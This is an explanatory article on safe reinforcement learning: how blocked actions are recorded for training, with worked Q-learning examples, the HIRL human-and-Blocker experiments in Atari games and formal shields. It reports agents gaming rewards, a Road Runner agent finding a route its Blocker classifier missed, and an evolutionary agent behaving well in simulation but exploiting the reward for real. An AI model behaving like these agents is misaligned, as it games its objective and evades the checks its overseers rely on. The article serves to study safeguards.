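# Training agents to avoid unsafe actions they were never allowed to take

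## How an agent can learn about an action it never took

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for what follows. The program normally finds out that an action is bad by taking it. Where a mistake could wreck a machine or hurt someone, engineers often let a human supervisor or a second program block an action before it takes effect. This prevents the accident, but it also removes the experience from which the program would have learned. Many designers therefore add the blocked action to the training data, usually with a penalty. What the program learns depends a good deal on how they record that action.

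### States, actions and values

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) explains the basic loop with drones that act as flying base stations for mobile phones. The learner is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is the *environment*. At each step the agent observes a *state* (its position, its battery level, where the users are), picks an *action* (move, hover, recharge) and receives a *reward*, a single number for how good the immediate result was. The environment then moves to a new state and the loop repeats. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state; in current systems it is usually a neural network. One run from start to finish, such as a game or a flight, is an *episode*.

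The agent's aim is to collect reward over the whole run, and that can mean giving some up now. A drone with a low battery earns most in the next minute by hovering over a crowd of users, but it may earn more in total by leaving to recharge. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, makes this precise with the *return*, a sum of future rewards in which each one shrinks by a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

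return = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it arrives immediately, 9 if it arrives one step later and 8.1 if two steps later. You can interpret the discount as a 10 per cent chance, at every step, that the run is about to end.

The *action value*, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the return it will get if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. Once these estimates are accurate, the agent can act well by picking the action with the highest value in each state.

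*Q-learning*, a standard algorithm, builds the estimates from *transitions*. A transition is the record of one step: the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. For each transition the algorithm makes one correction:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. The target is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, and the update moves the old estimate a fraction η of the way towards it, where η is the learning rate. If the step ended the episode, the target is the reward alone.

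Murphy works through an example with a row of three squares, where stepping off the far end earns 1 and every other move earns 0. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9 and η is 1. After the first episode, only the final step has a nonzero estimate, 1. After the second, the step before it has an estimate of 0.9, and after the third, the step before that has 0.81. Each episode carries the effect of the reward one step further back, and a penalty would spread in the same way.

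Q-learning provably converges to the correct values if the estimates are stored in a table with one entry per state and action, the agent never stops trying every action in every state, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Programmers make the agent pick a random action now and then so that it keeps trying them all. A neural network can replace the table and handle far larger problems, but the proof does not apply to it.

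SARSA is closely related to Q-learning and differs in one term. It uses the value of the next action that the agent's current policy picks, including random tries, whereas Q-learning uses the value of the best next action. SARSA is therefore *on-policy*, meaning that it estimates how well the current behaviour does. Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning that it estimates how well the best behaviour would do, and it can learn from transitions of any origin, such as those from older versions of the policy or the logs of another system. Its update needs four entries and works the same way if a designer has invented two of them.

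### What the check takes away

In ordinary supervised learning, the training data contain the right answer for each example, but a reinforcement learner gets only a score, and only after it has acted. Bista points out that outside a simulator, a drone cannot crash thousands of times to learn how bad crashing is, and a medical system cannot try dangerous treatments at random.

A *safeguard* is anything that checks an action before it takes effect. It may be a human, a classifier, a backup controller or a *shield*, which is software that computes the permitted actions from a safety specification and a model of the environment. The policy chooses the *proposed action*, and the *executed action* is the one that reaches the environment. The two are the same unless the safeguard rejects the proposal and replaces it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022)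 describes the usual replacements: a fixed failsafe action, a random pick from the actions known to be safe, or the safe action nearest to the proposal.

The agent then sees the result of the replacement action, which may look ordinary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. A safeguard has to slow the car long before the edge, when nothing has visibly gone wrong. The car's sensors record a quiet stretch of road both before and after the intervention, so nothing in the data marks the proposed action as dangerous unless someone adds that information.

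### Six ways to record a blocked action

Suppose that in state s the agent proposes action b, the safeguard executes e instead, and the environment returns reward r and next state s′. The designer has these options:

- **No record.** The designer discards the step.
- **Naive record:** (s, b, r, s′). The proposed action goes into the data with the reward and next state that the replacement produced.
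- **Penalised record:** (s, b, r + p, s′), where p is a negative number. This is the naive record with a penalty added to the reward.
- **Executed-action record:** (s, e, r, s′). Only the replacement goes into the data, with its true outcome.
- **Both together.** The penalised record for b and the executed-action record for e.
- **Terminal penalty record:** (s, b, p, end). The proposed action goes into the data as if it had ended the episode with reward p.

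Krasowski and colleagues catalogue four of these, which they call "naive", "adaption penalty", "safe action" and "both". All four keep the real next state, which the replacement action produced. The terminal penalty record also replaces that state with an imaginary end of the episode. Penalised and terminal penalty records are *virtual transitions* because each describes a step that never happened, with a penalty the designer assigned.

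The choice of record depends partly on the learning algorithm. An on-policy method is designed to learn from actions its own policy picked, so the naive record and its penalised version suit it better than the executed-action record, which contains an action from another source. An off-policy method can learn from such actions too. Krasowski and colleagues note an advantage of the executed-action record, which is that it rewards the agent for the transition that really occurred. It is also the only single record whose entries all describe the same transition.

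The penalty, by contrast, is counterfactual. It represents an accident that nobody observed, based only on the safeguard's judgement that the accident would have happened. That judgement can be wrong. Under Krasowski and colleagues' definitions, a provably correct safety check never passes a dangerous action, but it may reject a safe one because it approves only what it can verify. An agent trained on penalties from such a check learns to avoid some safe actions as well.

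When a safeguard wrongly blocks a harmless action, the agent doesn't find out that the action was harmless. Each time the agent proposes it again, the safeguard blocks it again and adds another penalty to the training data, so the error persists. If a human or a classifier instead lets a dangerous action through, an accident follows, but the data then include the action's true outcome, which can correct the mistake.

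The size of the penalty also carries little information. Designers usually set the same penalty for every blocked action, whether it would have caused minor or severe damage. When the safeguard replaces a blocked action with the nearest safe one, some designers scale the penalty with the distance between the two. That distance measures how far the blocked action lay outside the permitted set, which may have little to do with how much harm it would have caused.

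### A worked example at a cliff edge

A small calculation shows how much depends on the record. A robot stands at a cliff edge and can propose two actions, *shortcut* and *detour*. The shortcut leads over the edge. The detour leads to a path, and two steps later the robot reaches its goal, collects a reward of 10 and the episode ends. All other steps earn 0 and the discount factor is 0.9. The first square of the path is therefore worth 9, and the detour is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. A shield stands guard: whenever the robot proposes the shortcut, the shield executes the detour. Once the estimates have settled, Q-learning gives the shortcut these values:

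| Record of the blocked shortcut | Value of the shortcut | What the robot prefers at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| None | its initial value | depends on the initial value |
| Naive | 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | a tie |
| Penalised, p = −5 | −5 + 8.1 = 3.1 | the detour |
| Executed-action | its initial value | depends on the initial value |
| Both together, p = −5 | 3.1 | the detour |
| Terminal penalty, p = −5 | −5 | the detour |

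The naive record produces a tie because, in the data, both actions lead to the path. This is true and harmless while the shield is on. Alshiekh and colleagues accept it as one of two workable designs. The best policy may well include unsafe proposals, but the shield turns each of them into a safe action, so the agent never has to learn to avoid them. This design requires the shield to stay on permanently. Without it, the robot at the cliff would choose at random between staying on the path and walking over the edge.

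Their other design assigns a punishment to the blocked action, so the agent can learn that the action is unsafe without ever committing a violation. Even then, they see no guarantee that the final policy will avoid unsafe actions, and they keep the shield on after training. The table is consistent with this, since it describes one state that the robot visits repeatedly and does not apply to a state with no transitions in the data.

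With the executed-action record, every time the robot proposes the shortcut, the algorithm corrects the value of the detour and leaves the value of the shortcut unchanged. If the programmer started all estimates at 10, the detour's value falls to 8.1 and the shortcut's stays at 10, so the robot never stops proposing the shortcut. If the programmer started them at 0, the detour's value rises to 8.1 and the shortcut's stays at 0, so the robot avoids the shortcut. It does so only because of the initial estimates and has learned nothing about the cliff. With a neural network, even these outcomes are uncertain, because correcting one estimate can shift the others.

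The stuck value of 10 also distorts the values of other states. One step before the edge, the true value along this route is 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, but Q-learning uses the highest value at the edge and computes 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the robot could instead take an inland road worth 8, it would still choose the cliff route on every run.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) proves that when the data record the executed action, Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened, provided that every action is executed in every state infinitely often. A safeguard that always blocks an action violates this condition. Random exploration does not help, because the safeguard also blocks the action when the agent proposes it at random.

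They also ran an experiment in which the safeguard's decision depended on the agent's policy. The agent chose whether to do a task in simulation or for real, and in either setting it could complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. In the real task, the reward was 2 for proper completion and 3 for the exploit. Before the agent acted for real, a supervisor simulated its policy. If the simulated agent used the exploit, the supervisor aborted the real run and the agent received −3. After ten million steps, Q-learning chose the real task and proposed the exploit in all 100 training runs, and the supervisor kept aborting it. The data recorded the −3 as the reward for "abort", an action the agent had not proposed.

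Langlois and Everitt consider it an advantage when an agent's learning ignores interventions, because the agent then has no incentive to avoid them and the supervisor can still see its attempts. In the same environment, an evolutionary algorithm, which selects policies only by the total reward they earn, found a different solution, which was to behave well in the simulation and use the exploit in reality. They add that Q-learning would also take interventions into account if its data included the proposed action, since the safeguard would then count as part of the environment. The naive and penalised records both include that action. Designers who want an agent to learn from being stopped therefore have to accept that it may learn to avoid being stopped without learning to avoid the unsafe action.

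### How large the penalty has to be

The Q-learning update determines how large a penalty must be, at least when the estimates are stored in a table. With the penalised record, the estimate for the replacement e settles at r + γ max Q(s′, a′), and the estimate for the blocked action b settles at the same value plus p. These values differ by p, whatever the rewards are and however long the episode lasts, so any negative p, even −0.01, ranks the blocked action below its replacement. If the safeguard picks its replacement at random, the estimate for the blocked action settles at the average value of the replacements plus p, which is still below the value of the best replacement.

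This ranks the blocked action below its replacement, but not necessarily below every other safe action. If the robot at the cliff could also wait, and waiting were worth 2, the penalised shortcut would still rank above waiting, at 3.1. This doesn't affect a robot that always takes its top action, but one that sometimes takes its second choice will propose the shortcut before waiting. A penalty of −7 would lower the shortcut's value to 1.1, which is below the value of waiting.

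The condition is different for the terminal penalty record, because the blocked action is worth exactly p, regardless of the value of the replacement. The robot prefers a safe action only if p is below the return of the best safe action in that state. At the cliff, any p under 8.1 works, including zero. But p must be lower where the safe actions have lower returns. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1, the goal gives no reward, and the safe way home takes 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return of the safe route is about −8.8. A terminal penalty of −5 is higher than that, so the robot would prefer a quick end to the long walk and keep proposing to jump.

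A designer can rule this out in every state by setting the terminal penalty below the lowest return possible. No return can be lower than the lowest (negative) reward divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. If no single reward is lower than −1, this bound is −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10 at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.99 it is −100, so the penalty has to be much larger than the ordinary rewards.

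A very large penalty for a blocked action does no harm when the agent stores its estimates in a table. A neural network, however, typically learns by reducing the squared error of its estimates, so an error of 100 counts ten thousand times as much as an error of 1, and correcting the estimate for one blocked action can distort the estimates for nearby safe actions. A very small penalty is also a problem, because the network's ordinary error hides a gap of 0.01 between two actions. Both conditions on the penalty are therefore only minimum requirements when a network replaces the table.

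As a side effect, on-policy learning spreads the penalty to earlier states. Q-learning doesn't, because it updates the state before the edge using only the value of the best action at the edge, so that earlier state is worth 7.29 whatever the penalty. SARSA averages over the actions the robot actually proposes. If random exploration makes the robot propose the shortcut on one visit in ten, and the data contain a terminal penalty of −5, the edge is worth 0.9 × 8.1 − 0.1 × 5 = 6.79 and the state before it is worth 6.11. A larger penalty lowers both values further, and a large enough one makes the robot avoid the whole area, including the safe detour.

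## A human blocks an Atari agent

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) was an early test of this idea in AI safety research. The goal was for an agent to learn a task without causing a single catastrophe, even at the start of training, when it knows nothing. The paper defines a catastrophic action as one that the human overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances. For example, a car learning to drive may go too slowly, but it may not hit a pedestrian. The overseer doesn't have to write down a definition, because the actions they block serve as one. The tests used Atari video games, where accidents harm nobody and an agent can play millions of frames.

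### A predecessor with lava pits

Two of the authors, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Owain Evans, had already worked on a simpler version. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a grid in which reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and entering a lava pit gives −200. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the overseer sends no action to the environment. The agent receives a reward of −200 or lower and observes that it is still on the same square. It gets no signal that a human was involved. In the experiments, a program played the human's part to save labour.

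The resulting record is (s, b, p, s), a virtual transition that leads back to s. The value of the blocked action b settles at p + γV(s), where V(s) is the value of the best action in s. At the cliff edge from the worked example, where the detour is worth 8.1, a penalty of −5 gives the shortcut a value of −5 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 2.29. The agent prefers the safe action whenever p is below (1 − γ)V(s). If the safe action has a positive value, any negative penalty is enough. On the 20-step walk home, which is worth about −8.8, p has to be below −0.88. With a penalty of −0.5, the agent could propose the blocked action forever for a return of −5, which is better than walking home.

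Abel and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse an allowed action can be than the best one. Suppose the overseer estimates the value of every action with an error of at most β, and blocks each action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate in that state. The overseer then never blocks the best action, because at worst that action's estimate is β too low and another's is β too high. Any other action the overseer allows is at most 4β worse than the best. The proof covers the actions that reach the environment while the overseer is at work, but not what the policy would do alone.

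### How the Blocker takes over

Saunders and colleagues call their scheme HIRL, for human intervention reinforcement learning. It works as follows:

1. The human sees the current state and the action that the agent proposes.
2. If the action is safe, the human lets it through. If it is catastrophic, the human sends a safe action to the game instead and replaces the reward with a penalty.
3. The system stores every state and proposed action, with a label for whether the human blocked it.
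4. The researchers pause the game and train a classifier, the *Blocker*, to predict the human's decisions. They test it on labels that they held back from its training.
5. The Blocker takes over from the human. It blocks and penalises actions in the same way and never stops overseeing the agent.

The agent therefore learns from a variant of the penalised record that substitutes the penalty for the replacement action's reward instead of adding the two. With a table of values, the agent then ranks the blocked action below its replacement whenever the penalty is lower than that reward.

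The researchers had to invent the catastrophes, since nobody minds if an Atari agent loses.

| Game | Stipulated catastrophe | Learning algorithm | Replacement for a blocked action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The agent's paddle enters a zone at the bottom of the screen | A3C | Move up |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | Double DQN | The same action without firing |
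| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | A3C | The agent picks again |

A3C is an on-policy method that adjusts action probabilities directly, here after every 20 steps of play. Double DQN is a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network, and here it trained on a memory of up to a million past transitions. In Road Runner, much as in the lava grid, the agent picked actions until the Blocker accepted one, and only that action reached the game. The Blocker never blocked the action it rated least dangerous, so the agent always had a move.

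Saunders and Sastry personally oversaw the agents for about 4.5 hours, slowing the games down and watching every frame. The Blocker, a small image-recognition network, then oversaw 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed. It took the screen and the proposed action as input, gave a score between 0 and 1, and blocked the action if the score exceeded a threshold. Saunders and colleagues recommend starting with a very low threshold, which produces many false alarms, and raising it until the agent can learn the game. They accepted false alarms because a single miss would be a catastrophe.

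### Results in the three games

Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, the Pong and Space Invaders agents caused none and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

The Pong Blocker also worked for agents it had not been trained on. Saunders and colleagues tested it with A3C agents that had different settings, a Double DQN agent, and an agent they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker stopped every catastrophe, and all the agents still mastered the game.

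In Space Invaders, the penalty made it harder to collect examples during the human phase. The agent starts at the left of the screen, and after the human had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier for many episodes. It rarely went near the other two barriers, so the human had little to label there. Saunders and colleagues estimated that they would have needed 70 hours to collect enough examples. They solved this by starting some episodes in the centre or at the right of the screen.

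### An agent with penalties but no Blocker

To find out whether blocking was necessary, the researchers trained a second set of agents. A human blocked these agents' catastrophic actions at first, but later the actions went through and the agents only received the penalty. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty exceeded the highest return an agent could earn in an episode by 46 points and 15,000 points respectively, so an agent could never gain by causing a catastrophe. In Space Invaders, the algorithm clipped every reward to +1 or −1, so a penalty could cancel only one ordinary reward, which makes the comparison weaker for that game.

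These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate did not appear to fall to zero in any of the games. One plausible reason is that A3C picks its actions at random according to the probabilities it has learned, so it occasionally picks an unlikely one. Another is that continued learning undoes what the agent had learned about the catastrophe.

Saunders and colleagues tested both explanations by counting how often the Pong agent that still had its Blocker proposed a catastrophic action. They removed the randomness by making the agent always take its most probable action, and stopped the learning by setting the learning rate to zero.

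| Choice of action | Learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | On | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Most probable | On | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Random | Off | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Most probable | Off | 0 (0) |

The normal agent, in the first row, attempted a catastrophe about once in 83 episodes. Stopping its learning reduced the rate to a quarter of that, while removing only the randomness raised it to one in 13 episodes. The researchers conclude that learning was the problem. They don't explain the increase without randomness, but an agent that always takes its most probable action may repeat a mistake until new penalties correct it. They also found that after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between 0.000000001 and 0.3.

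### Why the penalty wears off

A neural network uses the same weights for all its inputs, so training on new data can overwrite what it learned from old data. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*, where "catastrophic" refers to the loss of knowledge, not to accidents. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) showed how it affects what an agent learns from penalties. Once an agent has learned to avoid a bad state, it stops producing data about that state. The old examples eventually drop out of its memory or, if the programmer keeps them all, become a vanishing share of the training data. The policy can then drift back, and the agent has to have the accident again to relearn to avoid it. In the conference version of *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) give the same explanation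 for their baseline's behavior.

Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a game in which a player walks on a hill, earns more reward the higher it stands and dies if it goes over the edge. The player only needs to walk up when low and down when close to the edge. A standard deep Q-learning agent quickly found a good policy, but with further training it started always walking uphill and died again. A large penalty for dying doesn't fix this, because the penalty has no effect once the transitions that contain it are no longer in the training data. Training more often on the stored catastrophes did not help either.

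A second network, the *fear model*, did help. It predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within a few steps. Half of its training examples came from dangerous states, no matter how rarely the agent still visited them, and the training procedure subtracted its prediction from the agent's value targets. On the hill, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. In the Atari game Seaquest, the fear model raised the reward but left the number of catastrophes about the same.

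The Blocker protects the agent from forgetting in a similar way, because it stores the knowledge of the danger in a separate network. That network gets no further training, so the agent's later experience can't change it. The policy itself may forget the danger, as it did in Pong, but the Blocker stops the dangerous actions it proposes from reaching the game.

A table of values doesn't have this problem, because an entry changes only when the agent tries that action in that state. The minimum penalties calculated for the cliff robot therefore don't show how long a network will retain them.

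### After the last penalty

After an agent loses its safeguard at the end of training, its safety depends largely on whether it also stops learning, because an agent with frozen weights can't forget anything further. The last row of the Pong table is encouraging, since it shows no attempts at catastrophic actions. But the probability of a catastrophic action rose and fell during training, so the safety of a frozen policy may depend on when the programmer freezes it. The test also covered only the situations that the agent met in Pong with its Blocker in place.

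If the agent keeps learning without penalties, it is worse off than the baseline agents, which received a new penalty each time they relapsed. Because the bottom of the screen is harmless in ordinary Pong, an agent that had forgotten the penalty would go there, receive its normal reward and have no reason to leave.

Saunders and colleagues avoided both situations by keeping the Blocker on permanently. Looking back in *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders was more hopeful about the policy. He expected that the agent would eventually stop proposing the blocked actions and should then be safe to deploy. The Pong agent that was still learning kept proposing them, even though it received a penalty for every attempt.

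### How the Road Runner agent got past the Blocker

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird that eats birdseed for points while a coyote chases it. Deep learning agents tend to discover that dying at a certain moment raises their score, because they then repeat part of Level 1, where they score more than on Level 2. The Blocker was supposed to prevent this strategy.

In the first version, deaths were rare early on, but after 16 million frames the rate climbed almost to that of an agent without oversight. The agent had learned to run along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker did not recognise this as dangerous, presumably because the corner looked different from the images in its training data. Saunders and colleagues compare the agent's exploration to a random search for inputs that fool the classifier.

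They then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to the 0.0001 they report as their final result, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

When the Blocker missed a fatal action in Road Runner, the agent could not learn from the death to avoid that action, because the game rewarded it for dying. The Blocker's classification also determined the penalty, so an unsafe action that it classified as safe was neither blocked nor penalized.

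### Catastrophes that need an earlier intervention

All the defined catastrophes were *locally avoidable*, meaning that the overseer could prevent them with a different action at the last moment. For example, a Pong paddle just above the forbidden zone can move up. Losing a point in Pong is not always locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. To prevent lost points, an overseer would need to be good at the game, and the Blocker would have to learn that skill too.

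Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested what happens without this restriction. They adapted HIRL to simulated tasks with continuous movement, including two versions of a game in which a puck has to reach a target without touching a barrier. In one version the puck can stop at once, and in the other it needs 13 steps to stop from full speed. HIRL prevented the catastrophes in the first version but failed in the second, and it also failed with a robot arm and a four-legged walker. It did reduce the number of catastrophes compared with an agent that had no Blocker. Xu and colleagues attribute this to storing safe and unsafe transitions in separate memories, a change they had made to counter forgetting. Their own method runs the policy in a learned model and blocks the current action if the predicted future contains a catastrophe.

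### How many hours the human needs

Saunders and colleagues give a formula for the human's time:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time the human needs for one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples needed to train the Blocker, and ρ is the number of observations the human must review for each catastrophic one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, and multiplying these gives about 4.4 hours of human time.

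The human needed so little time because a new agent constantly tries forbidden actions. After 200,000 frames the Pong agent had learned to avoid them, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the human had started with an agent at that stage, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. Training a Blocker therefore takes more human time when the agent responds well to penalties.

Other games would take even more human time. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a building full of ledges, and agents of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with ledges. The researchers estimate that a human would need at least a year to watch that many frames. Even at a tenth of a second per frame, which they consider the human limit, watching would take nearly a year of eight-hour days with no days off. At the pace of the Pong experiment, it would take more than seven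 years. They conclude that their implementation would not scale to other Atari games.

Where the scheme worked, however, it did save human time. In Space Invaders, Saunders and colleagues needed 4 hours to label about 40,000 frames, and they estimated that overseeing all 5 million frames of training would take 125 hours. At the same pace, it would take about 500 hours. The lower figure fits if the human labelled only every fourth frame, when the agent chose a new action.

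Later researchers reduced the number of labels needed. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, collected the human's decisions while a planner with a learned model of the environment controlled the agent. In a small island game where the agent must not fall into the water, 1,000 labelled steps were enough to train a Blocker that caught every dangerous action in a held-out test set. The agent still fell into the water 22 times during training, compared with 100 without a Blocker. The test set evidently did not cover all the situations that the agent reached later, a problem the Road Runner Blocker also had.

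Xu and colleagues needed three to five hours of labelling per task. They started some episodes next to the obstacle and hid the environment's penalty for collisions, so that the agent kept hitting the obstacle. This raises the share of catastrophic examples, in line with the formula, but is practical only where collisions do no damage.

### Whether the human can leave

In HIRL, the human supervises the agent for a few hours and then leaves for good. Saunders and colleagues saw this as a weakness and suggested calling the human back whenever the agent approaches an unfamiliar state. But then the software that detects unfamiliar states must never miss one, or a new kind of catastrophe could get past both the human and the Blocker.

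Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) examine the question mathematically in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In their model, an agent faces a series of situations and can either act or ask a mentor, who then shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance is the product of these probabilities, so small risks add up quickly. If deaths were independent, the final Road Runner agent, with its 0.0001 risk of death per frame, would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 frames.

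Plaut and colleagues first show that, in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never makes a mistake. This result applies to an agent that stops asking after 4.5 hours. They then show that the agent can become independent under two conditions. An action that the mentor would take in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar situations, and the mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes are harmless. Under these conditions, their algorithm's rate of questions falls to zero over time, and so does the difference between its risk of catastrophe and the mentor's. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to environments in which actions have permanent effects. Its agent acts alone in states close to those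 it has asked about and asks for help elsewhere.

Robot training still mostly relies on a human supervisor. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes current systems in which an operator watches the robot, decides when to take over and supplies the correction. In the new system, a learned module does these tasks, as the Blocker did in HIRL, but the operator remains on duty in case the module fails.

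## Formal shields and what to record when they replace an action

The Blocker in the Atari experiments was a trained classifier, so it could miss a dangerous action, as it did in Road Runner. Alshiekh and colleagues instead use software to compute a shield before training starts, from a written safety rule and a coarse model of how the environment can behave. If the model is correct, the shield cannot miss a dangerous action. Somebody has to supply the rule and the model, but the method requires no human monitoring of the agent and no examples of accidents.

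### Computing a shield for a water tank

The paper's running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A controller opens and closes the inflow valve. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out at all times. The heater's energy use depends on the water level, but nobody knows exactly how, so the agent has to learn which levels use the least energy. The engineers do know that the tank must never overflow or run dry, and that the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds, because frequent switching wears it out.

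The designer writes these rules in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. It extends ordinary logic with operators such as G ("at every step") and X ("at the next step"). The rule that the tank must not run dry becomes G(level > 0). The rule for closing the valve is:

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

If the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it has to stay closed for two more steps. Each step lasts a second. The method covers only *safety specifications*, which are rules that a controller can break only at a definite moment. "The tank never overflows" is a safety specification, but "The tank will be full some day" is not, because no finite stretch of operation can prove it false.

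Software translates the rules into an automaton, a set of states and transitions that tracks everything relevant to a violation, such as how long ago the valve moved. A second automaton, the *abstraction*, describes what the water level can do. For example, when the valve is open, the level may stay the same or rise by up to 2 litres in a second. The abstraction leaves out the heater because energy use doesn't affect safety. Omitting such details keeps the calculation small even if the real environment is complicated.

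The software then combines the two automata into a game with 602 states. At each turn, the environment picks the next water level from those that the abstraction permits, and the controller sets the valve. The controller loses if it ever breaks a rule. A state is lost if the environment can force a violation from there whatever the controller does, even if no rule has been broken yet. The software identifies the lost states, and the shield permits an action only if none of the outcomes possible under the abstraction is a lost state.

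For the tank, the resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. An opened valve has to stay open for three seconds, and if nobody uses any water, the level can rise by 6 litres in that time, from 94 to the limit of 100. The tank can also lose 3 litres before a closed valve may open again, so the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if it might lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction. The shield may therefore block actions that are safe in the real environment. For example, if a household always draws a full litre per second in the morning, the level can rise by only 3 litres in three seconds, so opening the valve at 95 litres would be safe then, but the shield still blocks it.

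An error in the other direction is more serious. If the pipe can deliver 3 litres per second but the abstraction has a maximum of 2, the tank can overflow even with the shield on. The game counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the controller, so the shield's guarantee no longer holds once such behaviour occurs.

### Listing safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A designer can put the shield before or after the agent's choice. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions at every step, and the agent picks from the list. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent pick freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe. Only a post-posed shield blocks actions the agent has chosen, so the designer has to decide what to record only when using this kind. But the agent needs no information about a post-posed shield, and an engineer can even attach one to a policy that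 has finished learning.

After each correction, the agent makes two updates. One always uses the executed-action record. For the other, the designer chooses either the naive record or a variant of the penalised record that has a punishment (a negative reward) instead of the replacement action's reward.

The agent can also submit a ranking of several actions instead of a single one. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe action and chooses an action outside the ranking only if every ranked action is unsafe. Suppose a robot in a grid ranks north, east and south, in that order, with a wall to the north and another robot to the east. The shield executes south. The agent updates south with its true reward and can punish both north and east, although it took only one step. If south were unsafe too, the shield would execute west, and the agent could update all four moves at once. A ranking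 gives the agent more information, but only about the states it visits.

Whether an action is safe can depend on what happened earlier. At 50 litres, the controller may close a valve that has been open for ten seconds but not one that opened a second ago. If the agent sees only the water level, it is punished for closing the valve at 50 litres only some of the time, and its estimate of the action's value settles somewhere in between. For this reason, when Alshiekh and colleagues argue that learning still converges with a shield, they assume that the agent also observes the shield's internal state. They also assume that the shield picks replacement actions by a fixed rule.

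### Results with and without punishment

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on five tasks. Two were grid worlds in which a robot used tabular Q-learning to learn to visit coloured regions in a given order. In the 9 by 9 grid, the robot was not allowed to hit a wall or stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. In the 15 by 9 grid, it had to avoid the walls and another robot that circled the centre. Computing the shield took 2 seconds for the 9 by 9 grid and 0.6 seconds for the 15 by 9 grid.

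Only the robots without a shield received negative rewards, and the robots with a shield tended to learn faster. In the smaller grid, large penalties for unsafe actions made a robot without a shield worse at its task. It earned less than an ordinary robot with neither penalties nor a shield, and also less than a robot with both.

Punishment did not help in the larger grid. The only version that found the best path used a ranking of three actions and no punishment. The robots that received punishments, or that submitted a single action, settled on a worse path. This is surprising because, in a table of values, a punishment lowers only the estimate for the blocked action and should not change the ranking of the safe ones. The paper doesn't explain the result. The robots may not have finished learning, or the punishments may have fallen on moves that were unsafe only while the other robot was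 in the way, and so discouraged those moves at other times.

In the third task, a simulated car had to drive clockwise around a block, and a deep Q-network chose its heading. The car trained with a shield and no punishment never crashed and learned faster than the car trained without a shield, which was still crashing at the end of training.

The fourth task was the Atari game Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing when it had plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers on board. The agent obeyed both rules and scored about as well as without a shield. The agent learned from the screen image alone, but the shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers directly from the simulator, which would not be possible with a real submarine.

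The researchers also tested the shield on the water tank. Q-learning and SARSA both found an optimal policy with and without the shield, but much sooner with it.

None of these experiments switches the shield off after training. Alshiekh and colleagues caution that punishment alone doesn't guarantee a safe policy. The shield also keeps the agent out of the lost states, so it never practises recovering from them, whatever the designer records.

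### Four records compared on a drone and a pendulum

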